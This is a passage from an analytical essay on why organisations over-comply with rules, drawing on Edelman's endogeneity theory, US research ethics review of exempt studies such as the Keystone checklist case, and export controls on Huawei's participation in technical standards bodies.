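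The university's lawyer did not attend these meetings and rarely spoke to the EPA outside the required reports. The lawyer prepared documents on the assumption that the agency would interpret them to the university's disadvantage, and remained hostile into the final weeks of the decree, so the safety officers repeatedly had to mend relations. The lawyer's attitude did not change despite years of cooperation and an earlier settlement, negotiated with the same EPA attorney, that the university's leaders thought very reasonable. This caution is not obviously irrational, since a lawyer has to plan for a dispute, but the safety officers knew more about what the EPA would accept.

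Professors and technicians also differed over a rule that seems much simpler, the federal requirement that laboratories keep containers of hazardous waste closed. One scientist asked how tightly, since some acids will explode under a tight cap, and whether an inspector would cite a laboratory that had capped 72 containers out of 75. Professors tended to regard such rules as nonsense and left them to their students and staff. Technicians, who could not ignore an inspector, worried about punishment. Their frantic cleaning before inspections sometimes caused accidents when someone poured chemicals that react with each other into the same container.

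The steel plant put on a similar show for visitors. On the day of a tour, the machines had their safety guards, the floor was clean and workers wore protective equipment. By the next day, the guards were off and the floor was oily again. A worker who had received no safety training had signed a form saying they had.

Truck drivers fit the theory less well. The American limit on working hours clearly required a driver to stop driving within 14 hours of starting work and then rest for 10. Drivers who falsified their logbooks knew what the rule meant. They broke it because dispatchers wanted loads delivered on time, and because waiting at a customer's warehouse counted towards the 14 hours. Legal ambiguity is not needed to explain this under-compliance.

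Gray and Silbey hypothesise that people who see the regulator as an ally obey the rules more often, but they did not measure this or choose their sites as a representative sample. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that a job title does not predict how a person will read a rule. Two data protection officers under the same law could likewise read it differently if one regularly talks to the national regulator and the other knows the regulator only through reports of fines.

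### When the regulator does not defer

The main challenge to Edelman's theory concerns its last stage, in which legal officials accept what organisations have built. Gilad's *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) argues that the theory largely ignores how regulators shape a rule's meaning, and that firms and regulators construct that meaning together, through agreement and dispute.

Gilad studied a British rule that financial firms must pay due regard to customers' interests "and treat them fairly". After a series of scandals over unsuitable products, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, launched an initiative in 2004 to make firms apply this principle throughout their business. For the 2012 paper, Gilad analysed 16 of the FSA's speeches and interviewed 61 people, mostly from banks and insurers. The FSA's speakers presented fairness mainly as a matter for senior management and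 company culture. They mentioned senior management 165 times, but mis-selling, the problem behind the initiative, only 17 times.

Firms first concluded that they already treated customers fairly and so had nothing to change. Gilad thinks managers were fitting the new demand into their existing view of their business, not acting tactically. When the FSA pressed them, firms decided that they lacked only evidence of their fairness, so they set targets and compiled reports for the regulator, largely from information they already had. Some also equated fairness with customer satisfaction, although an FSA official had warned that satisfied customers "may have been treated very unfairly".

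The FSA did not defer to the industry by accepting this as compliance. In June 2008 it reported that 87% of large and medium-sized firms had failed its review, and it gave firms individual plans to complete by December.

But Gilad's evidence also partly supports Edelman. Gilad had enough information to classify the changes at 16 firms. All 16 introduced training or awareness measures, which across the industry included quizzes, mouse mats and tea cups. Nine changed how they paid their own staff, for example by linking bonuses to customer satisfaction. None changed the commissions it paid to independent distributors, although these encouraged mis-selling. Banks went on selling unsuitable loan insurance until the competition authority banned the product. The FSA cancelled its final review in November 2008, when the financial crisis took up its resources.

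The two accounts may describe different institutions. A judge sees an employer once, years after the events, and relies mostly on documents that the parties supply. A financial supervisor deals with the same firms continuously and can reject their first answer, although it may lose interest or run out of staff before it gets a better one. Gilad chose this case because the rule was extremely vague, so firms may have less influence on meaning under more precise rules.

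Organisations probably have more influence over a rule's meaning now than in 1964, because many rules leave them to define it. Huising and Silbey (2021), in *Accountability infrastructures*, trace a shift since the 1980s towards models in which regulated organisations set standards, design programmes and even handle enforcement themselves. The GDPR's requirement that institutions demonstrate their own compliance is one example, and the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves are another.

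### When formal structures change anything

A structure that began as a symbol can still do some good. Albiston (2019), in *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*, treats when this happens as a question that Edelman's book leaves open. Gray and Silbey describe a 2011 study by Kellogg that gives part of an answer. It examined two American hospitals that had to cut junior surgeons' working weeks from about 120 hours to 80. The hospitals resembled each other, faced similar pressure and designed very similar compliance programmes, but only one reduced the hours. In that hospital, staff of different ranks worked out a common understanding of the new rule in places such as lunchrooms. In the other, junior surgeons wanted the change just as much but had no such place to win over the people who made the schedules.

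Huising and Silbey (2011), in *Safe science through relational regulation*, found something similar in laboratories. Front-line managers who knew the people doing the work could arrange practical accommodations that kept that work "close to compliant", without expecting the gap between rule and practice to disappear. In both settings the written programme mattered less than whether someone who knew the work could get it changed. Krieger and colleagues' finding suggests that courts, too, would learn more by asking what happened to the last ten complaints than by asking whether a procedure exists.

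### Predictions that differ from rational caution

Under the rational caution model, a hospital that risks a large fine should be stricter than a small charity that no regulator is likely to visit. If practices instead spread through consultants, professional associations and shared templates, both may use the same consent form and approval procedure. Their practices should also change when the profession's advice changes, even if the penalty and the wording of the law stay the same.

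The two views also differ on the effects of weak enforcement. In Calfee and Craswell's railway example, a lower chance of liability gives the railway a reason to run more trains. Edelman expects weak enforcement to give organisations more freedom to design visible forms of compliance, so they can add offices and policies while the threat remains small. These offices and policies need not reduce the risky activity, whereas a cautious railway reduces it by running fewer trains.

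These predictions are difficult to test because copying can be rational. Once judges accept a common procedure as evidence of good faith, an employer can protect itself at little expense by adopting it, so both views predict that it will do so. Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger note that a practice that starts as a gesture can become good business once courts reward it. The most informative test would therefore compare organisations in the early years of a law that have the same advisers but different exposure to penalties. Sutton and colleagues' study covers the early years but does not compare employers by the penalties they faced.

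Edelman's theory is also better at explaining lenient readings than strict ones. If managers shape a law's meaning, we would expect them to shape it to suit themselves, as they did with grievance procedures. Universities gain little from refusing their own researchers' projects, so the theory can explain these refusals only if the compliance office has interests of its own, such as making its approval indispensable. This is plausible, since Gray and Silbey cite research in which middle managers gained authority by championing legal requirements. But it makes the theory similar to the argument about an officer who bears the blame and gets none of the benefit.

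Finally, the theory assumes that the law is ambiguous, so it would not easily explain why an organisation keeps restricting an activity that the text plainly exempts, even after the regulator has confirmed the exemption in writing.

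## Does caution persist where the text is plain? Ethics review of low-risk research

American rules on research ethics come close to that situation. The Common Rule exempts surveys, interviews and several other kinds of low-risk study, and guidance from the US health department (HHS) has allowed universities to let researchers start these studies without prior review. The four explanations predict different things. If doubt about the standard makes universities cautious, their caution should fade where the standard is clear. If the text is too broad, universities should exempt more studies once the government widens the exemptions. If readers misunderstand the rule, their policies should contain mistakes about it. If compliance professionals create the rule's meaning, review should continue for as long as the profession treats it as normal.

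### What the rule exempts and who decides

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) quoted the six exempt categories then in force in *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects* (2012). They covered:

- ordinary teaching methods, studied in schools and similar settings
- tests, surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour, with a limit on sensitive answers
- the same methods without that limit, if the subjects hold or seek public office or a federal statute guarantees confidentiality
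- existing data, records or specimens that are public, or that the researcher records without identifying anyone
- evaluations of public benefit programmes that the head of a federal department or agency runs or approves
- taste tests and food quality studies that use safe ingredients

Surveys and interviews lose the exemption only if the researcher records answers in a way that can identify the person and a leak could reasonably expose that person to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation. A survey that records names and asks about radio programmes is therefore exempt, and so is an anonymous survey about drug use, but a survey that records names and asks about drug use is not. Some studies are harder to classify, such as interviews that record nurses' names and ask about their managers.

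The AAUP pointed out that governments normally list what they forbid and allow the rest. The Common Rule instead lists the research that needs no approval and requires approval for everything else, much as Article 6 of the GDPR permits only listed uses of data. The AAUP reported in 2012 that Germany and the Netherlands required ethics review only for clinical medical trials.

The regulations do not say who decides whether a study is exempt. HHS recommends, but does not require, that it be someone other than the researcher. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, nearly all institutions follow this recommendation. The centre adds that deciding whether an exemption applies means interpreting both the regulations and the study, so the text is less plain than it looks.

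The binding text does not require an administrator to confirm an exemption, but doing so follows published advice. Imposing further conditions after confirmation has much less support. Under the old rule, the policy did not apply to exempt studies at all, so nobody had to approve their consent forms or questions.

### What universities did with the exemptions

Loe, Winkelman and Robertson (2016), in *An assessment of the human subjects protection review process for exempt research*, examined the written policies of the 50 American research institutions with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. They found that many institutions frequently put exempt research through the same process as research that needs full approval, which they called over-compliance, and that this took up the time of board members and staff.

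The study covered policies, so it does not show how strictly boards applied them. Loe and colleagues warn that one of their counts may be too high, because many institutions had no clearly stated policy on exempt research. The 50 institutions that receive the most federal money also have the most to lose from a federal sanction, so smaller colleges may behave differently. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that universities stay cautious where the text exempts an activity.

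*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) compares how different boards handled the same observational study at 43 primary care clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The researchers had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, in which one or more experienced board members decide without a full meeting. Ten sites gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too risky. One site exempted it, although it did not qualify. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286, and staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process. Two sites insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants.

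Other studies found less extreme variation. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*, an article in the trade press, describes a survey by Elaine Larson of Columbia University and colleagues in which boards took from one to 303 days to review the same protocol. Most gave it expedited review, some exempted it, and 17% sent it to the full board. Expedited review took a median of 30 days, compared with 25 for full review. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed a hospital improvement study at 14 sites. Two boards reviewed it at a full meeting and 12 used expedited review. Approval took 14 days on average, but the local researchers had taken an average of 45 days to submit their applications.

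All of these boards worked under the same federal rule, so its text alone cannot explain why they differed, though unclear wording could have left room for them to do so. Patel and colleagues thought that vague definitions and conflicting interpretations might have contributed to the slow submissions. Most of the boards were also choosing between two levels of review for studies that needed review, so we can learn more from these comparisons about how boards use discretion than about whether they ignore a clear exemption.

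In the Illinois White Paper, *Improving the System for Protecting Human Subjects* (2005), a University of Illinois group led by C. K. Gunsalus called this pattern "mission creep", in which boards take on more work than they can handle well. The group blamed unclear definitions, fear of lawsuits, exaggerated precautions against a federal shutdown of research, a habit of rewarding good paperwork over hard ethical thinking, and universities' decisions to apply federal requirements to research without federal funding. The paper is an argument and does not measure how much each cause contributes, but most of these causes would remain if the government made every definition clear.

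The AAUP explained why the federal rules spread to research without federal funding. To receive federal money, an institution must promise that all its non-exempt research on people meets ethical standards, whoever pays for it. It may design a separate system for privately funded work. According to the AAUP, most institutions don't because they fear lawsuits from research subjects and cannot risk losing their federal funds.

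The AAUP read 28 of the more than 1,100 responses to a government consultation in 2011. Many organisations objected that a board or its representative had to approve an exemption. Others complained that boards demanded to see every interview question in advance, or required people to sign consent forms before a researcher could post them a questionnaire. The AAUP chose mainly scholarly associations in the social sciences and humanities, where it expected the strongest complaints, so the sample shows what researchers objected to but not how common these problems were.

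### The Keystone checklist

In the winter of 2007–2008, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that enforces the Common Rule, received rare national news coverage over an exemption at Johns Hopkins University.

Peter Pronovost, an intensive care doctor at Hopkins, had worked with Michigan's hospital association on the Keystone project to prevent infections from catheters placed in large veins. More than 100 intensive care units adopted a checklist. Staff washed their hands, cleaned the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, used full sterile barriers, avoided the femoral site in the groin, and removed unneeded catheters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in December 2006. O'Reilly (2008), in *HHS shuts down Michigan patient safety study*, reports that the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter days to zero within three months,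 and the average rate fell by 66%.

An anonymous complainant told OHRP that nobody had properly reviewed the research or obtained the patients' consent. Hopkins replied that its own part was exempt and that the Michigan hospitals had been doing quality improvement, not research. On 19 July, OHRP (2007) rejected both arguments. Pronovost had asked for the exemption for public benefit programmes, but the Hopkins board had granted the one for existing data. The board received the application in September 2003, and the hospitals collected the data between March 2004 and September 2005, so the data could not have been "existing". OHRP added that quality improvement can also be research. The grant application had declared non-exempt research on human subjects, and the published article called the checklist a "study intervention" and stated hypotheses about it. OHRP concluded that Hopkins should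 have obtained full approval and dealt with consent for both the patients and the staff who treated them.

In its follow-up letter of 6 November, OHRP noted that Hopkins had told Pronovost to suspend the project until a board had approved it. Hopkins was also checking its other quality improvement proposals that sought federal money, and would refuse to consider exempting any that lacked proper review. It had rewritten its policy too, but OHRP found one sentence too permissive. The sentence said that checking whether an established programme works, in order to improve it, was not research on human subjects. OHRP wrote that this "is not always true".

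The public protest began on 30 December, when the surgeon Atul Gawande called the decision "bizarre and dangerous" in the *New York Times*, according to Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*. The American Hospital Association wrote to the health secretary on 4 January 2008, and members of the Society of Hospital Medicine wrote to Congress. On 15 January OHRP answered that it had never stopped hospitals from using the checklist and objected only to research on it without the required protections. Its answer was accurate, but O'Reilly and others had reported that OHRP ordered the hospitals to stop collecting data, and many doctors took the decision as a shutdown.

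On 14 February OHRP (2008) closed the case. It accepted that the checklist was now proven, that hospitals were using it only to treat patients, and that Hopkins received only data without identifying details. The project was therefore no longer research on human subjects and needed no approval. Hopkins had obtained approval anyway, on 4 January, and OHRP said the university wished to "go above and beyond" the requirements. It added that the original study would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent. In a public statement the next day, OHRP's acting director, Ivor Pritchard, said that the regulations offered "great flexibility and should not have inhibited this activity".

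O'Reilly's *Michigan patient safety study gets HHS approval to resume* reports that Ezekiel Emanuel, then head of bioethics at the National Institutes of Health, thought OHRP had in effect admitted a mistake. OHRP did not say so, and its letter left the 2007 findings in place.

Pronovost then asked how the rules would apply if other states adopted the programme while Hopkins studied the results. OHRP replied on 30 July in *Indwelling Catheter QI Procedures* (2008), treating the programme separately from the study. It told each hospital to ask whether it was running the programme for a research purpose or altering it to answer a research question. If it was doing neither, the rule applied only to the data collection. Even within the data collection, the infection counts identified nobody, and the anonymous staff surveys were exempt. Pritchard maintained that this was consistent with the earlier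 findings.

### Whether Keystone justified the caution

OHRP was right about the wording in 2007, because an exemption for existing data does not cover data that a hospital has not yet collected. Matt Weinberg, a bioethicist at New Jersey's health department speaking in a personal capacity, told O'Reilly that the rules were clear and the researchers had tried to take the easy way out. Lawrence Gostin, a health law professor, was more critical of the system but acknowledged that OHRP might have interpreted the law correctly. The Hopkins board had placed fewer restrictions on the project than the text required, so Keystone is poor evidence that OHRP punishes universities for using an exemption correctly.

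The Hopkins case is better evidence for caution in borderline cases than in plain ones. If the board had chosen expedited review in 2003, which took six weeks on average by O'Reilly's account, it could probably have waived consent as well. Instead, it mistakenly exempted the study, which led four years later to a finding of violation, a suspended project and an audit of other work. A board that compares these outcomes has good reason to review any study that might not be exempt. It has little reason to review an ordinary opinion survey, because OHRP is unlikely to find that such a study needed approval.

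The board would also have remembered a much heavier sanction. In July 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study, OHRP suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins. Studies of patients with life-threatening illnesses could continue, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*, and the university called the order "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous". Although no survey caused that order, a compliance officer who knows that the regulator once stopped a whole university's research may see that as a possible consequence of any mistake. The data protection officer who thinks only of the maximum fine reasons the same way.

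OHRP's claim that the rules were flexible all along is only half convincing. The regulations did include expedited review and consent waivers, but neither of OHRP's 2007 letters to Hopkins mentioned them. OHRP pointed them out after more than six weeks of public protest. The test it set out in July 2008 is also hard for hospitals to apply with confidence, because the same checklist and infection counts can fall inside or outside the rule depending on why the hospital is using them. The text was therefore unclear on quality improvement, and caution there fits the rational account well. That account doesn't explain why review persists for ordinary surveys.

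### What the wider exemptions changed

The government published a revised Common Rule in January 2017, and its main requirements took effect on 21 January 2019. It has eight exempt categories, up from six. One new category covers brief, harmless experiments with adults who agree to take part, such as solving puzzles under noisy conditions. Surveys that collect sensitive answers along with names can also now be exempt if a board first conducts a "limited IRB review", which checks only that the study protects privacy and confidentiality. A 2015 draft included plans for an online tool whose answers researchers could rely on as a safe harbour, but the final rule omitted it.

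At the VA, the use of exemptions grew sharply. Tsan (2025), in *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*, analysed audits from 107 to 109 VA research facilities. Auditors there check every consent form each year and about a third of all studies. The table compares two years from before the change with two from after it.

| VA research | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 |
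|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt studies, share of all active studies | 6.1% | 6.2% | 15.8% | 21.9% |
| Studies needing continuing board review, share of those audited | 83.2% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 46.9% |
| Required consent missing or unsigned, per 10,000 forms | 3 | 10 | 39 | 12 |
| Required health privacy authorisation missing, per 10,000 | 56 | 66 | 143 | 85 |

The share of exempt studies was flat for three years and then more than tripled as studies moved to the new rule. This is the expected result if the old rule's text was too broad, and it shows that caution is not simply a fixed habit. However, the VA is a centrally managed federal department, so its facilities may adjust to a new rule faster than independent universities do.

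Tsan also concludes that the revision weakened protection, because missing consent, missing privacy authorisations and research during lapsed approvals all became more common. The evidence for this is thin. Consent failures had already risen by 2018, before the new rule applied, then peaked in 2021, during the pandemic, and by 2024 were only slightly more common than in 2018. These failures occurred in studies that still required consent, so use of the new exemptions did not directly cause them. Tsan suggests that confusion over the new requirements distracted institutions, which is possible. The number of studies conducted during a lapse in approval rose from zero in 2016 to two in 2024. Serious unexpected harms related to research showed no significant trend.

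University policies have changed less than the VA figures might suggest, though a few documents cannot show how common any practice is. University of Pikeville's *Exempt Review Criteria* (2024) correctly notes that federal regulations do not require signed consent for exempt studies. The board may still require signed consent or changes to the study, and it must approve later modifications in advance. At the University of Nevada, Reno, exempt review resembles an ordinary ethics review done by fewer people. Reviewers use a worksheet and, under *566. Exempt Review and Approval*, consider whether the design minimises harm and maximises benefit, whether researchers tell participants that taking part is voluntary, and whether the study protects their privacy.

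The four-question test separates these policies from Methodist University's. Pikeville's administrators understood the rule and chose to go beyond it, so training would not change their policy. Methodist's *Exempt Review* says that "exempt" refers to continuing review and not to the general requirements for informed consent. This misreads the federal rule, because the exemption also removes the Common Rule's consent requirements, unless a particular category imposes its own. Training might correct that explanation. A university is still free to require consent as its own policy, and many researchers would want to obtain it anyway.

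While the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences was preparing for the revision, Paal (2017), a university official, told board members that some oversight of very low-risk projects would probably remain, because the university's accrediting agency had its own requirements and the university had added others. An accreditor's standards do not depend on how clearly the government writes its exemptions. This is close to what Edelman would expect, since professional bodies are setting the standard used in practice. Going beyond the federal rule can also be rational for the university, which may lose its accreditation even if it breaks no federal rule.

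The CITI Program, which sells research ethics training, also observes that institutions often underuse exemptions because they apply the criteria more conservatively than the regulations require. It calls this understandable because teams worry about making a decision that feels final.

Some universities have considered relaxing their review of low-risk research. A commentary quoted in Overlawyered's *Great news someone is reining in the IRB* (2020) described a pilot that the University of Chicago was about to launch, which would let social scientists begin a study without review if they judged it low-risk. The commentator estimated that well over 95% of the protocols reaching the university's social science boards were either exempt or eligible for expedited review, and considered the plan entirely lawful. That is true for the exempt studies but doubtful for the expedited ones, because at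 least one board member must still review them if the Common Rule applies.

Limited IRB review may itself have kept boards involved. Molly Klote, who directed OHRP until July 2025, said in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) that it was unclear whether the procedure had achieved what OHRP hoped. Klote's impression was that it did not work, but Klote had no data and did not want to change the rule without any, because every change at OHRP had such large effects on universities. A plausible reason for the failure is that a university that must send some exempt surveys to its board may find it simpler to send them all.

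Klote had also planned to adapt a VA tool for studies funded by HHS. The tool uses branching questions to determine whether a project is research and whether it is exempt. Work on the HHS version stopped when Klote left. Enforcement had also weakened by then. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, reported that OHRP had shrunk to about 10 staff in 2025, compared with about 40 at full staffing. If universities mainly fear OHRP, their policies should now loosen, while those that answer to accreditors or worry about lawsuits have little reason to change. Comparing policies from 2024 with later ones would help separate these motives.

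### The case for wider review

Defenders of review outside the binding text rely partly on the researcher's conflict of interest. A researcher who decides that a study is exempt saves weeks of waiting and may be wrong about the rules. HHS gives this reason for its advice. The Keystone case supports the argument only in part, because Pronovost asked for an exemption that did not fit and the board then granted a different one that did not fit either. One of the VA sites in Green's study made the same kind of mistake. A second reader catches some errors, but only if that person knows the categories well.

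Defenders also point to harms that the exempt categories don't cover. The survey exemption depends mainly on what might happen if answers leak, and it does not address pressure to take part. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences typically does not let teachers require their own students or staff to join a study, even an exempt one. A student who fears a bad grade can't easily refuse even a harmless questionnaire, so the university's rule adds a protection missing from the federal text.

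Chodos and Lee (2015), in *Journalists, district attorneys and researchers*, describe a different gap. The federal rules don't specify what review, if any, is needed for health research that examines hospitals and clinics instead of individual people. If a researcher's data revealed that a particular clinic gave poor care, the clinic and its employees could suffer, even though the regulations don't count them as research subjects. Chodos and Lee therefore want ethics boards to be involved. They also note that without a federal standard, boards treat similar studies differently.

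The AAUP disagrees with much of this. It distinguishes harm from the research method, such as giving a patient a drug, from harm caused by storing the data badly. Surveys, interviews and observation in public places mainly carry the second kind of risk, and the AAUP sees no reason to think ethics boards are especially good at judging data security. It recommends exempting all such research on autonomous adults, with no conditions and no board to confirm the exemption. This goes too far in the case of a student given a questionnaire by a teacher, because the student's problem has nothing to do with data storage.

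But the defenders' examples justify specific questions more than a full application for every exempt study. A form could ask whether the researcher has power over the participants, or whether the results could identify a clinic, and send only those studies to a reviewer. Researchers could test whether such a form would protect people as well as review does. Klote told Defino that federal agencies can waive parts of the Common Rule to run randomised trials of new procedures, and had drafted an agreement for the VA to pay for a coordinator for five years. VA officials had agreed to it verbally but had not signed it when Klote lost the post.

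## Does official clarification change behaviour? Huawei and technical standards bodies

If the people who apply a rule have merely misread it, an authoritative correction should change what they do. A letter from HHS, for example, should be enough to correct Methodist University's explanation of the word "exempt". The US government put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List to keep American technology from it. American engineers then stopped speaking in meetings where Huawei was helping to write the technical standards for 5G mobile networks. Between 2019 and 2024, the government issued several clarifications of its export controls to address this problem.

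### Why a draft standard can count as an export

Technical standards let a phone from one manufacturer work on a network built by another. Companies write them in standards bodies such as 3GPP, which covers mobile networks. They submit proposals and revise drafts in working groups until they agree. Huawei took part in more than 400 of these bodies, according to *Department of Commerce Announces Safe Harbor for Huawei Participation in Standards Development* (2020), an alert from Gesmer Updegrove, a law firm that advises standards bodies.

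BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on 16 May 2019. Exporters then needed a licence to give them nearly anything that the regulations cover, including off-the-shelf components and basic technology, as the law firm Wiley explained in *US Commerce Department Authorizes the Release of Technology to Huawei*. Technical information counts as technology even when it is spoken, so an American engineer who explained an unpublished proposal to a working group could be exporting it to any Huawei delegate present.

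The regulations do not apply to "published" information, which anyone can obtain without restrictions on sharing it. They count talks at meetings open to the interested public as published. A finished standard usually qualifies, but a draft on a members-only website or a remark in a closed committee may not.

BIS quickly recognised part of the problem, and on 20 May it issued a temporary licence that allowed companies to work with Huawei where a "duly recognized international standards body" needed this to develop 5G standards. In August it removed that permission because it had decided that the existing regulations were sufficient for such work. But a lawyer could easily have concluded that the work did need a licence, since BIS had issued one for it in May.

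To replace the permission, BIS posted an opinion in the FAQ section of its website, as ANSI's *Commerce Department Extends Waiver to US Companies for Limited Business with Huawei* (2019) reported. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* (2019), officials confirmed that public information was exempt, then listed what needed a licence if it disclosed controlled technology to a listed company:

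- taking part in non-public working groups, committees or calls
- sending emails or sharing documents on a closed website
- giving presentations in private settings
- exchanging position papers or drafts with no intention of making the technology public

The item on drafts suggested that an engineer could circulate a paper meant for publication. The items on closed meetings made no exception for material meant for publication, so the same engineer might have needed a licence to discuss the paper at one.

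### How the readings split

Kevin Wolf, by then a partner at Akin Gump, had run export controls at the Commerce Department during the dispute over intrusion software. He told FreightWaves that most releases of technology in international standards work were "clearly published", and that participants with good legal advice could be confident of this. But the advice had to cover each body's own procedures, and a company might belong to dozens of bodies.

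*Standards Bodies Are Under Friendly Fire in the War on Huawei* (Schwartz, 2020) reports that the bodies took one of three courses. Some expelled Huawei. Some opened every call and meeting to the public, which made companies reluctant to reveal their plans and did not suit bodies that reserve drafts for paying members. Many kept Huawei as a member but barred American companies from any work in which it was directly involved. *5G Standards Group Struggles to Balance Tech with Politics* (Dano, 2019) reports that by June 2019, 3GPP members were already changing how delegates from Huawei and American companies could deal with each other.

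Gesmer Updegrove describes a further split between standards bodies and their members. Some bodies decided that they complied with the rules, but cautious American companies disagreed and "self-isolated", while Huawei continued to influence the 5G standards. Industry and government sources similarly told Reuters, in a report the South China Morning Post carried as *US Commerce Department said to be drafting rule*, that American engineers sat in silence while Huawei gained a stronger voice.

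Schwartz worked at a law firm, and Gesmer Updegrove's clients wanted the rule changed, so both had reasons to stress the damage. A column in RCR Wireless, a trade publication, described unified standard-setting as continuing at 3GPP despite the restrictions. The Washington think tank ITIF (2021) examined patents, submissions and leadership posts at 3GPP and the International Telecommunication Union, and devoted a chapter to why Americans should be concerned even if the metrics gave no reason to panic.

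Companies other than Huawei could also benefit. Chen's *Who steps into the void?* tracked the proposals of 67 companies on neither side of the dispute through 535 3GPP meetings. Companies gained influence if they were technically able to replace one of the separated sides or if they connected the two. That makes it harder to say how much of the Americans' lost influence went to Huawei.

The companies that stayed silent in closed meetings had read the rule correctly, because BIS had said in writing that such disclosures needed a licence. If Wolf was right, they were over-complying when they stayed silent in sessions open to the public. Neither Schwartz nor a later analysis by the think tank CSIS mentions a company that BIS punished for standards work, but a company's lawyer had more to fear from a violation than from silence in a meeting. The August 2019 clarification therefore gave cautious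 companies more reason to stay silent.

### A quick correction at the IEEE

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional association, publishes journals and develops standards such as those for Wi-Fi. On 22 May 2019, six days after the listing, IEEE (2019) told its volunteers that a "Listed Person" could not see submitted papers until IEEE had accepted them for publication. This in effect barred Huawei's staff from peer review, since reviewers have to read papers before they are accepted. IEEE also said that listed persons could not order an IEEE coffee mug for shipment from the United States.

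The next day, the IEEE Standards Association, which runs the organisation's standards work, took a more permissive position. It relied on the exemption for open meetings to let Huawei's representatives attend public sessions, submit proposals and vote. Both statements were based on the same regulations, but the difference had some basis in the text, because standards meetings were open to anyone who paid the fee, whereas peer review is confidential.

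The China Computer Federation said it would suspend its dealings with IEEE, and IEEE asked the US government for clarification. The government answered that export controls did not apply to IEEE's publication activities, according to the South China Morning Post (2019). On 2 June IEEE replaced its statement with one that readmitted Huawei employees as reviewers and editors and distinguished a listed company from the people who work for it. Employees could also order mugs for delivery to their homes again. IEEE told the press that it had taken the stricter approach only to protect its volunteers and members, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees*.

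IEEE reversed its policy within 11 days, which is the best evidence in the case that correction works. But the government's answer came at the same time as the Chinese protest, which had given IEEE another reason to abandon its strict reading. IEEE's question was also unusually easy to answer, because reviewers help to prepare papers for publication. Standards bodies posed a harder question, because many of them did hold the closed meetings that BIS had described.

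### The June 2020 rule

Six Republican senators complained to the administration in April 2020 about the effect on American companies. On 18 June BIS withdrew its advisory opinion and published an interim rule that allowed companies to release certain technology to Huawei and its listed affiliates without a licence, to help develop or revise a standard. The technology had to be either "EAR99", meaning that the regulations cover it but the control list does not name it, or on the list only for anti-terrorism reasons. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage* described this as a return to the position before the listing, when companies could have disclosed such technology to Huawei without a licence. Disclosures for commercial purposes still needed a licence.

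The rule also required the work to take place in a "standards organization". BIS took its definition from Circular A-119, a government document on how federal agencies should use private standards, which lists five attributes: openness, balance between interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. Gesmer Updegrove called the rule good news but objected that only the parts on transparency were relevant to export controls. A body with no formal appeals process might fall outside the rule even if it published everything it wrote.

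The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported in *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) that it had received 22 relevant comments, 18 of them from associations and industry organisations. All the commenters generally supported the rule, but most said that it had not resolved the uncertainty. Their main complaint was that it covered only Huawei. Other listed companies attended the same meetings, and BIS kept adding companies to the list. In bodies organised by national delegation, participants declare their country but need not name their employer, so an engineer might not know that another listed company was in the room, which made permission to speak to Huawei of little use.

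The Finnish manufacturer Nokia ran into this problem in August 2021, when it stopped its technical work with the O-RAN Alliance, which develops specifications for radio networks, because three Chinese members, Kindroid, Phytium and Inspur, were on the Entity List (Telecompaper, *Nokia suspends work with O-RAN Alliance on US sanctions concerns*, 2021). Nokia returned the next month, after the alliance had changed its procedures (TechRadar, *Nokia resumes work with the O-RAN Alliance*). The 2020 rule gave no permission for any of the three, so Nokia's lawyers had not misread it.

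### The revisions of 2022 and 2024

BIS rewrote the rule in September 2022 and again in July 2024.

| | June 2020 | September 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Companies under the Entity List's main provision | Any party the regulations restrict |
| Material | Low-level technology | Low-level technology and software, and some encryption | Same as 2022 |
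| Setting | A body that fits the circular's definition | Work on a voluntary standard meant for publication | Work on any standard already published or meant for publication |
| Legal effect | No licence needed | No licence needed | Outside the regulations |

The most useful change in 2022 was defining the activity instead of the organisation, so a company no longer had to examine a body's appeals process. CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* also points to the addition of software and encryption, which standards bodies need to make 5G secure. Gesmer Updegrove's *Dept. of Commerce Gives Industry What It Asked For Regarding Entity List* (2022) welcomed the new rule as clear in most respects, though lawyers would still have to analyse the type of technical work.

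BIS announced that the 2022 permission applied to all entities on the Entity List, but the binding text was narrower, so a company that relied on the announcement could have broken the rule. BIS had written the permission into one section of the regulations but was listing more and more entities under others, over 400 since June 2020 by its own later count. The permission also did not lift separate restrictions on military end users or on Russia and Belarus.

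Only nine relevant comments followed, and six still described a chilling effect. One organisation expected its legal department to keep it out of any meeting that a listed party might attend. Others asked whether the permission continued after a standard was published, when companies test their products against it. They also asked about voluntary standards that governments later make compulsory, as happens with international aviation rules. Another commenter said the rule had reduced its compliance burden.

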